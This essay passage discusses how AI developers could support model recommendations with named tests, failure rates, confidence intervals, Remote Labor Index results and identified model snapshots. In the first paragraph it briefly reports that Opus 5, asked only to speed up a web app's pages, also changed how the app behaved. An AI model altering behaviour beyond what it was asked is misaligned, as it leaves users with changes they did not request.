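Readers can check a recommendation only if the developer names a test, describes its conditions and gives the failure rate. One claim in the Opus 5.5 launch post comes close. Anthropic asked the model to shorten the loading times of every page in a web app, and it succeeded 39 times out of 40. Opus 5 made smaller improvements and also changed how the app behaved.

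With 40 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 87% to nearly 100%. But all the attempts seem to have used the same app, which Anthropic doesn't identify in that passage. Like repeated trials of one benchmark task, they provide little evidence of how the model would do on a different app.

The Remote Labor Index is a better basis for a recommendation. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, well enough that a paying client would accept the work. Human judges compare each result with a professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark was released, though part of the increase may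 come from the stronger harnesses used for the newer models.

A developer could use such a result to write that its model, with a stated harness and effort level, finished about 16% of these projects to a client's standard. This sounds less attractive than "best for the most ambitious work", but the customer would know to budget for a person to check and redo most of the projects.

The developer would also have to identify the model snapshot. OpenAI said it would regularly update the model behind the name GPT-5-Codex, so a customer who followed the September 2025 advice a few months later may have been using a different model from the one OpenAI tested.

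Many kinds of work have no suitable test. Anthropic suggests in its guide that people considering maximum effort should usually switch to a larger model instead. Mowshowitz, however, edits his articles with Opus 5.5 at maximum effort because he finds it better than Fable 5.2 at editing. Another writer could find out which model works better for them only by trying both on their own articles.

Osmani's guide has a section headed "Measure on your own work". The number of trials matters in these tests too. A model that fails one job in ten has a 35% chance of passing ten trials in a row and about a 4% chance of passing 30. A customer who sees 30 successes in a row can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate on similar jobs is below 10%.
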